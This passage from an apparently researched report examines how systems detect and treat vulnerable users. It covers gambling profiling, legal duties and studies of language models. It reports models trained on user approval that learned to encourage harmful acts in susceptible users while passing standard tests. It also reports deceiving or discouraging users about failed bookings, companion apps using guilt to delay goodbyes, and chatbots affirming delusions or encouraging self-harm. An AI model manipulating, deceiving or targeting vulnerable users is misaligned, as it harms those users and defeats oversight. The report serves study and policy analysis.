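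These reports don't establish that any teenager saw an ad because she felt worthless. *Online Manipulation* (2019), a longer article by Susser and colleagues, goes beyond this evidence in stating that journalists discovered that Facebook allows such targeting.

Aggregating data addresses only part of the concern. It can stop an advertiser from learning that a particular girl is miserable, but if the combined data showed that teenagers felt worst on Sunday evenings, the advertiser could still buy ads to run then.

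### Uber and passengers who are not themselves

In December 2016 Uber applied for a US patent, granted in 2020, on a system that predicts when a passenger is behaving unusually. *Predicting user state using machine learning* (O'Herlihy, Merchant and colleagues, 2020) describes an app that records typing mistakes, deleted characters, the accuracy of taps, the angle of the phone and walking speed. The system compares each measure with that passenger's own average and feeds the differences into a model, along with details such as the time and place of the request. If a passenger has taken too few trips, the system fills in with other passengers' data, which loses much of the benefit of a personal baseline.

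The model in Uber's patent learns from earlier trips on which monitoring or feedback suggested that a passenger was in an unusual state, so its training labels depend partly on drivers' impressions. The patent never defines an "unusual" state, though Axios' *Uber researches AI system to detect users in "unusual state"* (2018) describes drunkenness as a good candidate. The inventors give the example of a passenger so uncharacteristically tired that they have trouble finding the car.

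The proposed responses depend on the estimated probability. At a low probability, the system might assign a driver as usual and notify the driver. It might also move the pickup to a well-lit place or choose a driver with relevant experience. At a very high probability, it might not assign a driver at all.

These measures carry very different risks. A well-lit pickup point is useful to almost anyone, and a false alarm means a short walk for a sober passenger. Warning the driver tells a stranger that the passenger may be drunk, which helps only if the stranger is trustworthy. Cuthbertson (2018), in *Uber patent uses artificial intelligence to tell if you're drunk*, reports critics' fear that the system could expose vulnerable passengers. Refusing a car may spare a driver some trouble but leave a drunk person to walk or drive home. The patent does not show that Uber ever used any of these measures.

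### Gambling companies and their customers' records

Gambling is a better-documented case, because operators use their records on customers both to protect those customers and to sell to them. Problem gambling usually lasts much longer than a bad night, although the urge to bet rises and falls.

PwC's *Remote gambling research* (2017) combined survey answers with the account records of about 10,000 online gamblers. It concluded that operators could accurately detect problem gamblers using 22 markers from data they already held. One British operator, Sky Betting and Gaming, has trained models to find customers who need an intervention, according to DataIQ's *Sky Betting & Gaming bets on data science to spot problem gamblers*. The company's head of data science said the work would help steer its operations, customer relations and marketing teams.

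The same company was also sending marketing to a problem gambler known in the English courts as RTM. He received about two emails a day on average, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025), and The Guardian puts the total at more than 1,300 over two years. In *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), the appeal judge Warby records evidence that the company built its marketing profiles mainly from customers' transactions. Patterns of betting and spending are also among the main signs of harm.

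*Digital Profiling in the Online Gambling Industry* (Christl, 2022), an investigation of Sky Bet for the campaign group Clean Up Gambling, found that profiles in the industry include signs of vulnerability and addiction, which companies could use to target the people most at risk. Flutter, which owns Sky Bet, replied that outside firms help it steer social media ads away from vulnerable customers (Decision Marketing, *ICO probes Sky Bet as odds lower on sector data abuse*). The same data could serve either purpose, since a list of vulnerable customers to exclude from a campaign could also be used to target them.

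Britain's Gambling Commission has tried to ensure that online operators use signs of harm to protect customers, not to sell to them. Its *Remote customer interaction* rule requires operators to monitor customers for these signs from the moment they open an account. When the signs are strong, operators must stop marketing to the customer and block new bonuses. Staff must review each automated decision, and customers must be able to contest it. The Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2023) adds that commercial considerations should play no part in deciding whether to withdraw a half-completed bonus. But each operator defines what counts as a strong sign, so a company that earns a lot from heavy gamblers sets the threshold at which it must stop marketing to them.

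RTM sued, and in 2025 the High Court held that his gambling problem had impaired his autonomy too much for his consent to be valid. The Court of Appeal overturned that decision in April 2026 and is sending the case back to the High Court. Warby held that consent depends on what a person does to indicate it, such as ticking a box, and on how the company asked for it. The company does not have to prove the customer's state of mind. He left open a separate argument that using someone's data may be unfair if the company knew or should have known that something had overridden their will.

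If that argument succeeds, a company that detects a customer's vulnerability could have more responsibilities as a result. Without a duty to monitor, some companies might then prefer not to look for vulnerability.

### Four tests

The accounts and cases suggest four ways to tell protection from exploitation.

Whether a change protects or exploits a vulnerable user depends partly on whose interest it serves. A change can protect the user and still benefit the operator, as when a bank stops a fraud. Whether the operator would keep the change at a loss is therefore more revealing than whether it profits, though outsiders can rarely tell without the company's internal records.

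One test is whether the adaptation leaves the user more or less able to decide. The abilities listed in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* are a useful guide, even for people far above the legal threshold. For example, if a user is deciding whether to move money, an outsider can ask them after the chatbot's reply what they would lose by moving it, how that compares with leaving it, and whether they could still choose either. The test can miss flattery, which may sway even a person who understands every figure.

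One test is whether the person would endorse the change when rested. While he was gambling, RTM indicated that he agreed to the marketing, and the trial judge accepted that he wanted it. After he recovered, he went to court over it. Later opinions can also be unreliable, however. People tend to approve of a risky investment that made money and resent one that didn't, so they should be asked about the method, not the result. A person may also still believe something false after waking up. Blagrove and Akehurst's sleep-deprived volunteers stayed confident in answers that the questions had suggested. Users can judge the method fairly only if they know what the system did and why.

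One test is whether the change would still work if the operator told users the reason for it. Mentioning a penalty works just as well if the operator explains that people tend to overlook it late at night. Telling users to hurry would no longer produce the sale if the operator admitted doing so because frightened people buy more. An operator can run this test by disclosing the reason to a random half of users. Passing it doesn't prove that a change is harmless, because a free bet may tempt a gambler who knows exactly why the company sent it.

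The table applies the tests to four hard cases.

| | Serves the user? | Leaves them better able to decide? | Endorsed when rested? | Survives disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting tone that also lengthens use | Partly | Yes if it calms them, no if it costs them sleep | Probably the comfort, perhaps not the extra hour | The comfort probably does |
| Steering a distressed person towards treatment | Yes, unless the operator profits from referrals | Yes if it explains the options, no if it frightens them | Often | Yes, if the reasons given are true |
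| Withholding information from a tired adult | Possibly | No | Often not | Rarely |
| Suggesting a delay after a false alarm | That is the aim | Little change | The person is already alert and can say now | Yes, and it lets them correct the mistake |

Whether a comforting tone protects or exploits a distressed user depends on what the operator was trying to improve. Suppose a company tests two tones on distressed users. Both lower reported distress by two points out of ten, but conversations last 20 minutes with one and 35 with the other. If the company chooses the tone with longer conversations, comfort can't be the reason, because both tones reduced distress equally. At 3 a.m., the extra 15 minutes also cut into the user's sleep, which would improve their judgment more than the chatbot can.

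Steering someone towards treatment usually protects them. This becomes doubtful when the chatbot exaggerates the danger to make the person go, or recommends a paid therapy app that its operator owns. The chatbot steers fairly if it names several sources of help, gives the real reason for suggesting them and accepts a refusal, except perhaps when the person's life is at immediate risk.

Withholding information fails most clearly, because users can't weigh a fact they don't have. If the chatbot hides a better interest rate to keep an exhausted user from acting rashly, it makes the decision for them, even if the motive is good. It could instead give a short answer that starts with the penalty, then ask whether the user wants the rest now or tomorrow.

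A policy should be judged by its effects on everyone the detector flags rather than by a single conversation. The detector flagged the night-shift nurse by mistake. Her judgment is not weakened, so a suggestion to wait only takes up her time. An urgent sales message would not exploit a weakness in her either, but a policy of sending such messages to flagged users would exploit the tired people it reached. Most of the people flagged in the tiredness example were alert, so a fair assessment of any "protective" measure has to include the burden on them.

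When the tests give different results for a particular reply, the user's ability to decide should probably count most, because it is the easiest to check and matters whatever the operator intended. The interest test is more useful for judging how a company selects and trains its systems, where small choices about tone or timing affect millions of conversations.

### The paternalism objection

Someone who objects to protective adaptation as paternalistic could argue as follows:

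1. Adults who have the capacity to decide are entitled to make their own decisions, including unwise ones.
2. Most tired or upset users still have that capacity.
3. A chatbot that answers them differently because it expects them to choose badly interferes with their decision for their own good.
4. Such interference is wrong unless the person has agreed to it.

It would follow that protective adaptation wrongs most of the people it is meant to help, unless they have agreed to it.

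English law supports the right to make unwise decisions. Warby observes that, apart from the *Mental Capacity Act*, the law generally holds people with capacity to their unwise and even irrational decisions. Warning them doesn't take away that right, because a friend who says "sleep on it" still leaves the decision to them.

The claim about capacity is also largely correct. Even the trial judge who ruled for RTM accepted that RTM had capacity. Some users, such as the wedding guest, may lack the capacity to make a particular decision, but an operator cannot assume this about everyone who writes late at night.

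Users can agree in advance to how a chatbot adapts when they are tired. For example, a well-rested person might set their chatbot to show the penalty for any withdrawal they request after midnight, and to ask them again at nine the next morning before helping with the transfer. The chatbot would then be carrying out the user's own decision. People make a similar choice when they install *GamblingLess: In-The-Moment* to get support during cravings.

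The arrangement is hard to apply when the user writes at 3 a.m., "Forget that rule and help me now." If the chatbot complies at once, the arrangement achieves little. If it refuses, it holds the user to an earlier decision even if they have since learned that the bank is failing. A ten-minute delay before the rule lapses would be a reasonable compromise, because it gives an impulse time to pass without blocking a considered change of mind.

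Advance agreement must also be genuine. The High Court found that RTM clicked "accept and close" without thinking. A click like that may satisfy the law, but it isn't evidence that someone wants a machine to manage their late-night decisions.

Another reply is that light, reversible measures hardly interfere. A chatbot that states the penalty, mentions that the decision can wait and then answers in full delays the user by only a few seconds. But whether a measure is reversible depends on the circumstances. Waiting overnight is harmless if the rate will be the same tomorrow, but the user loses the offer if it really ends at midnight.

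Repeated false alarms also add up, even when each is a small burden, and someone who is often told they may be tired has good reason to feel managed. A system can avoid this by stating the penalty to everyone who asks about a withdrawal, because that singles nobody out.

The objection still applies to stronger measures, such as refusing to answer, imposing a long delay or telling a relative, unless the person agreed to them or faces grave and immediate danger.

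### The objection to covert inference

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about their savings, and it infers from the hour and some misspellings that they are drunk. It gives a simpler, more careful answer without mentioning the inference. The user is better off, but the operator has learned something about their drinking that they didn't choose to reveal. The user cannot correct a mistake they don't know about, and cannot tell what else the operator will do with the estimate. On one view, the inference therefore wrongs them even when the answer helps them.

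People constantly read one another's moods. A pharmacist who notices a customer's slurred speech and repeats the dose slowly has done nothing wrong. A chatbot also has to make some inferences to understand its user at all, since a sensible answer to "I can't sleep" takes into account that the person is unhappy about being awake.

But the customer can usually see that the pharmacist has noticed, and the pharmacist doesn't add a drunkenness score to a permanent file. So the objection is weak against a chatbot that responds to what the user has told it. It is much stronger against a system that measures things people don't mean to communicate, such as the angle of their phone in Uber's patent, and keeps the results.

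Being open about the inference removes part of the problem. The chatbot could mention that it is after 3 a.m. and that the user said they couldn't sleep, then offer a short answer first. The nurse could reply that she is at work and wants the full answer. But telling people they seem drunk will humiliate some of them, and a visible remark about distress could endanger a user whose violent partner reads their messages. If an operator couldn't decently mention an inference to the user, it should usually ask a neutral question or give everyone the same help.

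Openness also doesn't prevent later uses of the estimate. An operator can delete the estimate when the conversation ends and keep it away from sales staff, but it cannot always keep protection and marketing completely separate. To stop marketing to a gambler who shows strong signs of harm, the operator has to send an instruction to the marketing system. It can limit what this reveals by sending "do not contact" without the reason and putting the gambler on the same list as customers who dislike advertising.

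## How do language models treat users who seem vulnerable?

A language model can learn to exploit susceptible users without anyone intending it, at least in simulation. Studies of chatbots that people actually use have mostly found other problems. Some chatbots go along with whatever a vulnerable user wants or believes, and some behave toward all users in ways that may hurt vulnerable people most.

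### Targeting, accommodation and accidental harm

Targeting means that a system treats some people worse because they are susceptible. Accommodation means going along with a user's wishes or beliefs, whether or not the user is vulnerable. A system that treats everyone alike can also harm vulnerable users by accident, because they have more to lose.

| Pattern | In the savings example | Evidence that would reveal it |
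|---|---|---|
| Targeting | The chatbot urges a frightened user to move the money tonight but gives an alert user balanced advice | Susceptible users get worse replies to the same request |
| Accommodation | The user wants to move the money, and the chatbot agrees, as it would with anyone | Replies follow the user's wishes, whatever their state |
| Accidental harm | The chatbot tries to prolong every conversation, and the frightened user loses sleep | Everyone gets similar replies, but vulnerable users fare worse |

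Hiding signs of a user's state from the model could prevent it from targeting vulnerable users, but would not change a chatbot that agrees with everyone.

### How training on approval can produce targeting

After a model's initial training, developers adjust it by rewarding some replies over others. The reward can come from paid raters or from users, for example when they click a thumbs-up button. Users' clicks are cheap to collect, but users sometimes approve of replies that harm them.

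In this invented example, users rate replies from 0 to 10. Two in every 100 are susceptible, which here means they want permission to do something reckless and rate a chatbot highly if it encourages them.

| Model's behaviour | Rating from 98 ordinary users | Rating from 2 susceptible users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 8 | 4 | 7.92 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 2 | 9 | 2.14 |
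| Encouragement for susceptible users only | 8 | 9 | 8.02 |

The behavior in the last row earns the most reward, and training can produce it gradually. The model's replies vary by chance, so a few are encouraging. Susceptible users rate those replies highly, while other users give them low ratings. Training then makes encouragement more likely after messages like the ones susceptible users write and less likely after other messages. This difference grows over many rounds. It can develop without anyone labeling users as susceptible and without the model having a concept of vulnerability.

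The model does need a cue, such as a phrase or habit that is more common among susceptible users. If p is the probability that a user is susceptible, encouragement earns more than sound advice when:

9p + 2(1 − p) > 4p + 8(1 − p)

This gives p > 6/11, or about 55%. If only 2% of users are susceptible, a cue would have to be about 59 times as common among them as among other users to reach this threshold. Rarity makes protective detectors unreliable, but it can also limit exploitation, as long as wrong guesses are heavily penalized. If ordinary users hardly minded encouragement, the threshold could fall below 2%, much as it did for the seller of urgent messages in the previous section. A model with no cue would then score higher by encouraging everyone, which would be accommodation rather than targeting.

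### An experiment with simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval has this effect. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and now old model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Language models played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the model on both.

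In the main test, users told a therapy chatbot about urges to drink, gamble, steal or do something else harmful. Each conversation began with notes about the user, which implied that susceptible users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot and described the others as independent. The model learned to target susceptible users even when they made up only 2% of the total, although nobody had designed it to do so. It encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and continued to give the others appropriate advice.

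Notes that call a user gullible make susceptible users easy to identify, so Williams and colleagues also tested subtler cues, with equal numbers of susceptible and other users. In one version, the notes differed only in saying that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the susceptible users even faster. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by their later messages. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

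At those rates, targeting would be much less precise if susceptible users were rare. If they were 2% of the population, they would make up only about 7% of the people the model encouraged. The experiments therefore show precise targeting of rare users from clear cues and rougher targeting of common users from vague cues. They don't establish that a model would learn to target rare users from vague cues.

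Gullibility and a favourite colour are also lasting traits, and the experiments did not include users who were susceptible only when tired or upset. But if a model can use a favourite colour as a cue, it could presumably also use a late hour or a run of typing errors, if they predicted approval.

Two attempts to prevent the harmful behaviour had limited success. In the first, the researchers mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of it, the model remained nearly as harmful in the therapy conversations, although its scores on some standard tests improved. In the second, another model removed harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but it had a side effect in a separate setting where the chatbot's attempts to book tickets always failed. The filter stopped the model from learning to lie that the booking had succeeded, but the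 model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which is harder to notice.

Standard tests would not have revealed the targeting. After training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored about the same as the original on tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Those tests did not contain the cues that triggered the harmful replies. Having a targeting model write out its reasoning before replying did not help much either, because the reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

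No real people took part, and nobody knows how many users would reward a chatbot for harming them. The result is best read as proof that targeting can emerge from ordinary training. The later studies below examined commercial chatbots or simulated conversations with existing models, and researchers could not observe how the companies had trained those systems.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

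Companion apps offer friendship or romance with a chatbot. Most make money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases, so they tend to earn more from longer conversations. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined what six of these apps do when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye.

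In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving, such as guilt or a hint of something worth staying for. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellbeing app run as a public benefit corporation, used none in 200 replies. Such tactics are therefore avoidable, but the audit could not establish whether the other companies had instructed their models to use them or the models had learned them in training.

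The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults, who chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Extra time | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.2 | 16 seconds | 46 |
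| There is one more thing to tell the user | 3.6 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 1.0 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| The user has not answered | 1.5 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| The chatbot exists only for the user | 0.9 | 42 seconds | 70 |
| The chatbot grabs the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 seconds | 74 |

Promising one more thing was the most effective way to keep people in the conversation, and it worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen. People stayed out of curiosity rather than greater enjoyment. They recognised the reply as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, but it did not make them significantly more likely to want to quit or to criticise the app to others. A company that rewarded long conversations and watched for cancellations could therefore end up with this tactic without choosing it.

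The audit does not show that the apps target vulnerable people. They used these tactics after a short, casual chat with a new user who had given no sign of distress. The experiments used ordinary adults and did not test whether lonely or exhausted people stayed longer. Accidental harm is still plausible, because the same tactics could keep an exhausted user awake.

### Advice for people who want the wrong remedy

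General-purpose chatbots often give distressed users what they ask for. In *Adaptive Capitulation*, Lee (2026) ran 900 sessions with three commercial models. In every session, the user first said that the day had felt like dying, then that people treated them as past their prime at thirty. Finally, the user asked for something that might win respect: a luxury item, a famous partner, or weight loss through medication and perhaps surgery. The table shows how many replies out of 100 helped the user pursue this goal or endorsed it as a way to gain status.

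| Request | Claude 4.6 | GPT 5.4 | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A luxury item | 0 | 74 | 98 |
| A famous partner | 0 | 100 | 98 |
| Weight loss | 0 | 100 | 100 |

For every model and request, at least 83 of the 100 replies also told the user that the remedy would not solve the underlying problem. GPT and Grok usually gave this warning and then helped with the request. A typical GPT reply explained that a bag was not why people looked down on the user, then suggested how to choose one. Lee calls this pattern "adaptive capitulation" and fears that a distressed person will remember the shopping advice and ignore the rest.

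The 900 sessions provide less evidence than they seem to. Lee used only three conversations and set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so each set of 100 replies is close to one reply repeated. Lee also didn't test a calm user making the same requests. Without that comparison, the results show that the models accommodated vulnerable users but not that they targeted them, since GPT and Grok might recommend a bag to anyone who asks.

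Whether the accommodation did harm is also debatable. An adult who asks how to lose weight is entitled to an answer, and Claude also withheld information by refusing to give any shopping advice. Lee proposes that the chatbot include one brief suggestion that the distress has another source, without disputing what the user wants. Some of GPT's replies came close to this.

### How companion chatbots respond over several weeks

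A chatbot's behaviour may change as it learns more about a person. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 47,000 turns of real conversation, some donated by users of Character.AI and Replika and the rest from 110 people who talked to GPT-4.1 every week for four weeks. A language model sorted each user message into one of five categories, such as distress with an internal cause, and each reply into one of seven, such as advice or a follow-up question. The researchers then estimated how likely each kind of reply was after each kind of message.

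When users expressed internal distress, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely to give advice than Character.AI and 30 points more likely than Replika, which mostly asked questions. Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1's chance of asking a follow-up question fell by about 8 points a week when the distress was internal and 6.5 points when outside events had caused it. With internal distress, replies that set a limit, disagreed or referred the user elsewhere became more common, but only 8% of that increase was real disagreement.

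Chu and colleagues interpret this as gradual disengagement. The mix of user messages did not change detectably over the four weeks, so it does not explain the decline. But the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, so it may have needed to ask fewer questions by the fourth week. Referring a distressed person to human help can also be the right response. The chatbot's behaviour did change, but it isn't clear that the change harmed anyone.

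Comparing users comes closer to testing whether chatbots target vulnerable people. When high-risk users, those with high scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness, described distress caused by outside events, GPT-4.1 was 27 percentage points less likely to ask a follow-up question than it was with other users. Replika asked high-risk users more questions about internal distress and agreed less with their beliefs, the opposite of what we would expect if it were exploiting them. The researchers treat both results as exploratory. Only five of 518 comparisons passed their strictest statistical test, and all five concerned the topic of conversation, not the user's psychological risk or attachment to the chatbot. High-risk users may also have explained their problems more fully, leaving GPT-4.1 less to ask about.

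### The chat logs of 19 people who reported harm

The most detailed evidence of severe harm comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which examines 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. One died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. Most of the messages were to or from GPT-4o. A language model labelled the messages using 28 categories, and its labels agreed moderately well with the researchers' own (a kappa of 0.57).

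The chatbots flattered or affirmed the user in at least 70% of their messages and implied in 21% that they were conscious. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot.

The researchers checked by hand every message that the model had labelled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed that 69 were about suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in about 10%. Users expressed thoughts of violence towards others in 82 messages, and the chatbot discouraged violence in only 17% of those cases. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, 33% and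 17%.

These logs show that such exchanges happen and what the chatbots wrote at dangerous moments. They can't be used to estimate how common the exchanges are, because people joined the study only if they had been harmed and were willing to share their messages. All 19 logs show signs of delusion because the researchers excluded any that didn't.

The logs also can't show what caused the harm. If chatbots flatter unharmed users in 70% of messages too, flattery alone can't explain why these 19 people came to harm. Romantic messages may be linked to longer conversations because they keep people talking, or because people who are already absorbed write more of them. The figure of 7.4 may also partly reflect differences between users, because someone who engages in romantic roleplay every day adds many romantic messages, both their own and the chatbot's.

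The pattern looks like extreme accommodation. To detect targeting, researchers would need to compare the replies with those in logs from similar people who asked similar things without becoming deluded.

### Does assessing distress first lead to a better reply?

One remedy is to have the model assess the user's distress before it replies. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 4,200 simulated conversations. A language model played 30 invented people, based on features of 40 reported cases, whose distress increased over 16 turns until they mentioned harming themselves or others. Each person had two matched versions, both distressed, but only one held a delusion, such as believing that the chatbot was a god. Comparing the two separates the effect of the delusion from the effect of the distress.

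Without special instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 endorsed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies, Llama-3.3-70B in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53 to 61%. The delusion also made some models less likely to direct the user to sources of help. In the final, most dangerous phase, OLMo-3-7B directed the user to such help at least once in 66% of conversations without a delusion but only 22% of those with one. GPT-5.5, Claude and Llama-3.3-70B did so more often when the user was deluded.

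The weaker models did notice the distress. When asked to assess it during the last four turns, models rated it as at least moderate in 88% or more of cases, whether or not the user had a delusion. But the more consecutive replies accepted the user's false premise, the less likely a model was to suggest help later. The models treated deluded users worse than the matched users, probably because they went along with the deluded users' beliefs. The study therefore shows accommodation that mainly harms deluded people, though no model stood to gain from treating them differently.

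To test remedies, Aquilina and colleagues had four open models do an extra step before each reply and added the result to their instructions. They also tried a fixed safety instruction without the extra step. In this table, an odds ratio above 1 means the model directed users to help more often than it did with a plain reply.

| Added before the reply | Odds ratio for directing the user to help |
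|---|---|
| Assessment of distress | 1.88 |
| Assessment of delusion, with advice on how to respond | 1.91 |
| Advice on how to respond, with no assessment | 0.81 (not significant) |
| Summary of the conversation | 0.61 |
| Fixed safety instruction | 1.71 |

Assessing distress first made models more likely to direct users to help. At an odds ratio of 1.88, a model that would otherwise do so in 30% of its replies would do so in about 45%. But a fixed safety instruction, which requires no detection, did nearly as well on this measure.

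For users without delusions, the assessment also made replies less likely to enable harm (odds ratio 0.36). For deluded users, the odds ratio was 2.69 times as high, or about 0.97, so the assessment had almost no effect. The paper's abstract describes this as backfiring, but the results don't show extra harm.

The only method that significantly reduced the endorsement of false beliefs was assessing the delusion and generating advice on how to respond. This method depended on an unreliable detector. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the deluded messages, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the messages from users who were only distressed. Because the simulated users reacted to each reply, the conversations also diverged, so the comparison partly reflects differences between the conversations themselves.

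The results for GPT-5.5 and Claude suggest that stronger models may not need the extra step. Similarly, in the lonely-retiree scenario from *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, GPT-5-mini's crisis-detection score stayed at 9.87 out of 10, while GPT-4o's dropped sharply.

### Checking the reply instead of the user

A system could also look for replies that are likely to deepen distress, without estimating the user's state. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) presents such a detector, GAUGE, for harm that doesn't involve abusive language. As a model writes, it calculates a probability for every word it might use next. GAUGE tracks these probabilities for a list of emotional words and compares the pattern with one derived from dialogues that people had labelled safe or harmful.

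On a test set of labelled dialogues, the best version of GAUGE had an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.59 for Llama Guard, a widely used safety filter. An AUC of 0.67 is still far from reliable. GAUGE may also flag a sympathetic reply that names the user's hopelessness, because it contains the same emotional words as a harmful one. In a second test, GAUGE let through 6% of the harmful requests in a set designed around children's safety, and Llama Guard let through 97%. The 6% figure means little without the number of harmless requests GAUGE would block, because a filter that blocked everything would let through no harmful requests either.

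## What must systems detect, and what may they not do with it?

By December 2026, New York, California and China all required operators of some chatbots to respond when a user seems at risk of suicide or self-harm. A user who is only tired or drunk would not usually trigger these duties. The limits on what an operator may do with an estimate of someone's state are spread across AI, data protection and consumer law, and they cover passing states unevenly.

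### What companies say they look for

OpenAI has announced several responses to signs of distress, ranging from light to intrusive. According to WFXB's *OpenAI Making ChatGPT More Sensitive To Mental Health*, ChatGPT prompts people to take breaks from long conversations and helps them weigh personal decisions instead of giving direct advice. When the system detects acute distress, it may pass the conversation to a reasoning model, which the company says follows safety guidelines more consistently (Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025)). OpenAI also sends safety notifications to parents and has described letting users choose a person to be notified when they may need support.

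One of OpenAI's plans comes close to detecting a passing state. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reports that ChatGPT was to identify users who express feelings of invincibility after sleep deprivation. Such users may be about to do something reckless without being suicidal. But detection depends on what they choose to mention, and OpenAI admitted that its safeguards become less reliable in long conversations, so protection may be weakest when a user has been writing all night and is most tired.

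Anthropic runs a classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations on Claude.ai for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction about suicide or self-harm. When it finds either, a banner directs the user to a helpline or a trained professional. A novelist may therefore see the banner without anyone having concluded that the novelist is in danger. Anthropic has a separate procedure for assessing how specific and imminent the risk of suicide is when a concern arrives another way, such as through a third party's report. In 2024, Character.AI announced a simpler measure, in which certain phrases about self-harm would trigger a pop-up with a helpline.

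OpenAI's published figures mostly measure ChatGPT's replies rather than its detection, and none of those cited here is a sensitivity or specificity. The Decoder reports that after an update in October 2025, ChatGPT's replies followed the company's rules in 92% of tests about psychosis, up from 27%, and in 91% of tests about suicide, up from 77%. Failures fell by 89% and 61% respectively. Both reductions lie outside the 65 to 80% range that OpenAI announced for the same update, so the two sets of numbers probably come from different samples of conversations.

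### Whether a bad night can inform an advertisement

Companies' promises about advertising mostly concern the topics a user discusses, not the user's state. When Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use conversations with its AI to help personalise ads, it said it would exclude certain sensitive subjects, including health. OpenAI said in January 2026, before testing ads in ChatGPT, that it would keep them away from subjects such as health and mental health. Anthropic said the following month that Claude would remain free of ads.

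These exclusions should apply when someone tells a chatbot about their depression, because that is a health topic. But the person at 3 a.m. is asking about savings, a topic valuable to advertisers, and a rule about health topics would not obviously stop a company from showing them an investment ad while they are frightened. To cover passing states, a company would have to promise not to use any estimate of fear, tiredness or drunkenness to choose an ad, set its price or decide when to show it.

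Policy Circle's *AI regulation* warns that emotion recognition turns intimate states into signals that companies could use for targeted persuasion or price discrimination, and that privacy laws rarely treat emotional data as a separate risk. California's newest chatbot law restricts targeted advertising aimed at minors, so adults must rely on companies' promises and more general laws.

### American duties to detect

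New York imposes the clearest duty. Under New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), operators of AI companions must have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or expressions of self-harm, which must include referring the user to a crisis service. The law took effect on 5 November 2025, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

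California's duty to detect is less direct. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring the user to a crisis service "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". The word "detect" appears only in the reporting rules, but in *SB 1119* (2026) the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reads the law as requiring detection protocols. An operator that missed a vague hint could argue that the user had not "expressed" anything.

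From July 2027, operators must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they made in the previous year, without any personal information about users. That protects privacy but reveals little about accuracy. An operator using the first imaginary detector in the section on screening would report 11,335 referrals per million users, and the office could not tell from this number that 88% went to people who were not in danger.

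The law also lets a person injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A missed crisis could lead to such a claim, but an unnecessary referral probably would not, so operators have a reason to set a low threshold for referrals. A low threshold is sensible when the system only shows a helpline number, which is a minor annoyance to people who don't need it.

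The same incentive would be more troubling under SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which California's governor signed on 10 September 2026. Lecher reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) that if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm by a minor, its operator must alert the parents and could be liable for failing to act. An operator that fears lawsuits over missed crises but not over mistaken alerts would send too many alerts, including some to parents who are causing the distress.

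Adam's Law also affects adults' privacy. Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors, as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*.

Washington and Oregon passed chatbot laws in March 2026. Both go beyond California's first law by regulating how chatbots keep users engaged (Gluck, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Washington also requires protocols to identify eating disorders (MultiState, *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*).

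### A New York law that limits memory

A second New York law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, restricts what a chatbot may do with information about a minor's state. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reported its signing in October 2026. It covers nearly all general chatbots as well as companions. According to the text of New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), operators may not offer minors a chatbot with any of a list of unsafe features, and two of these bear directly on detection:

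- asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response to what the user wrote;
- using information about the user's health or well-being that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session.

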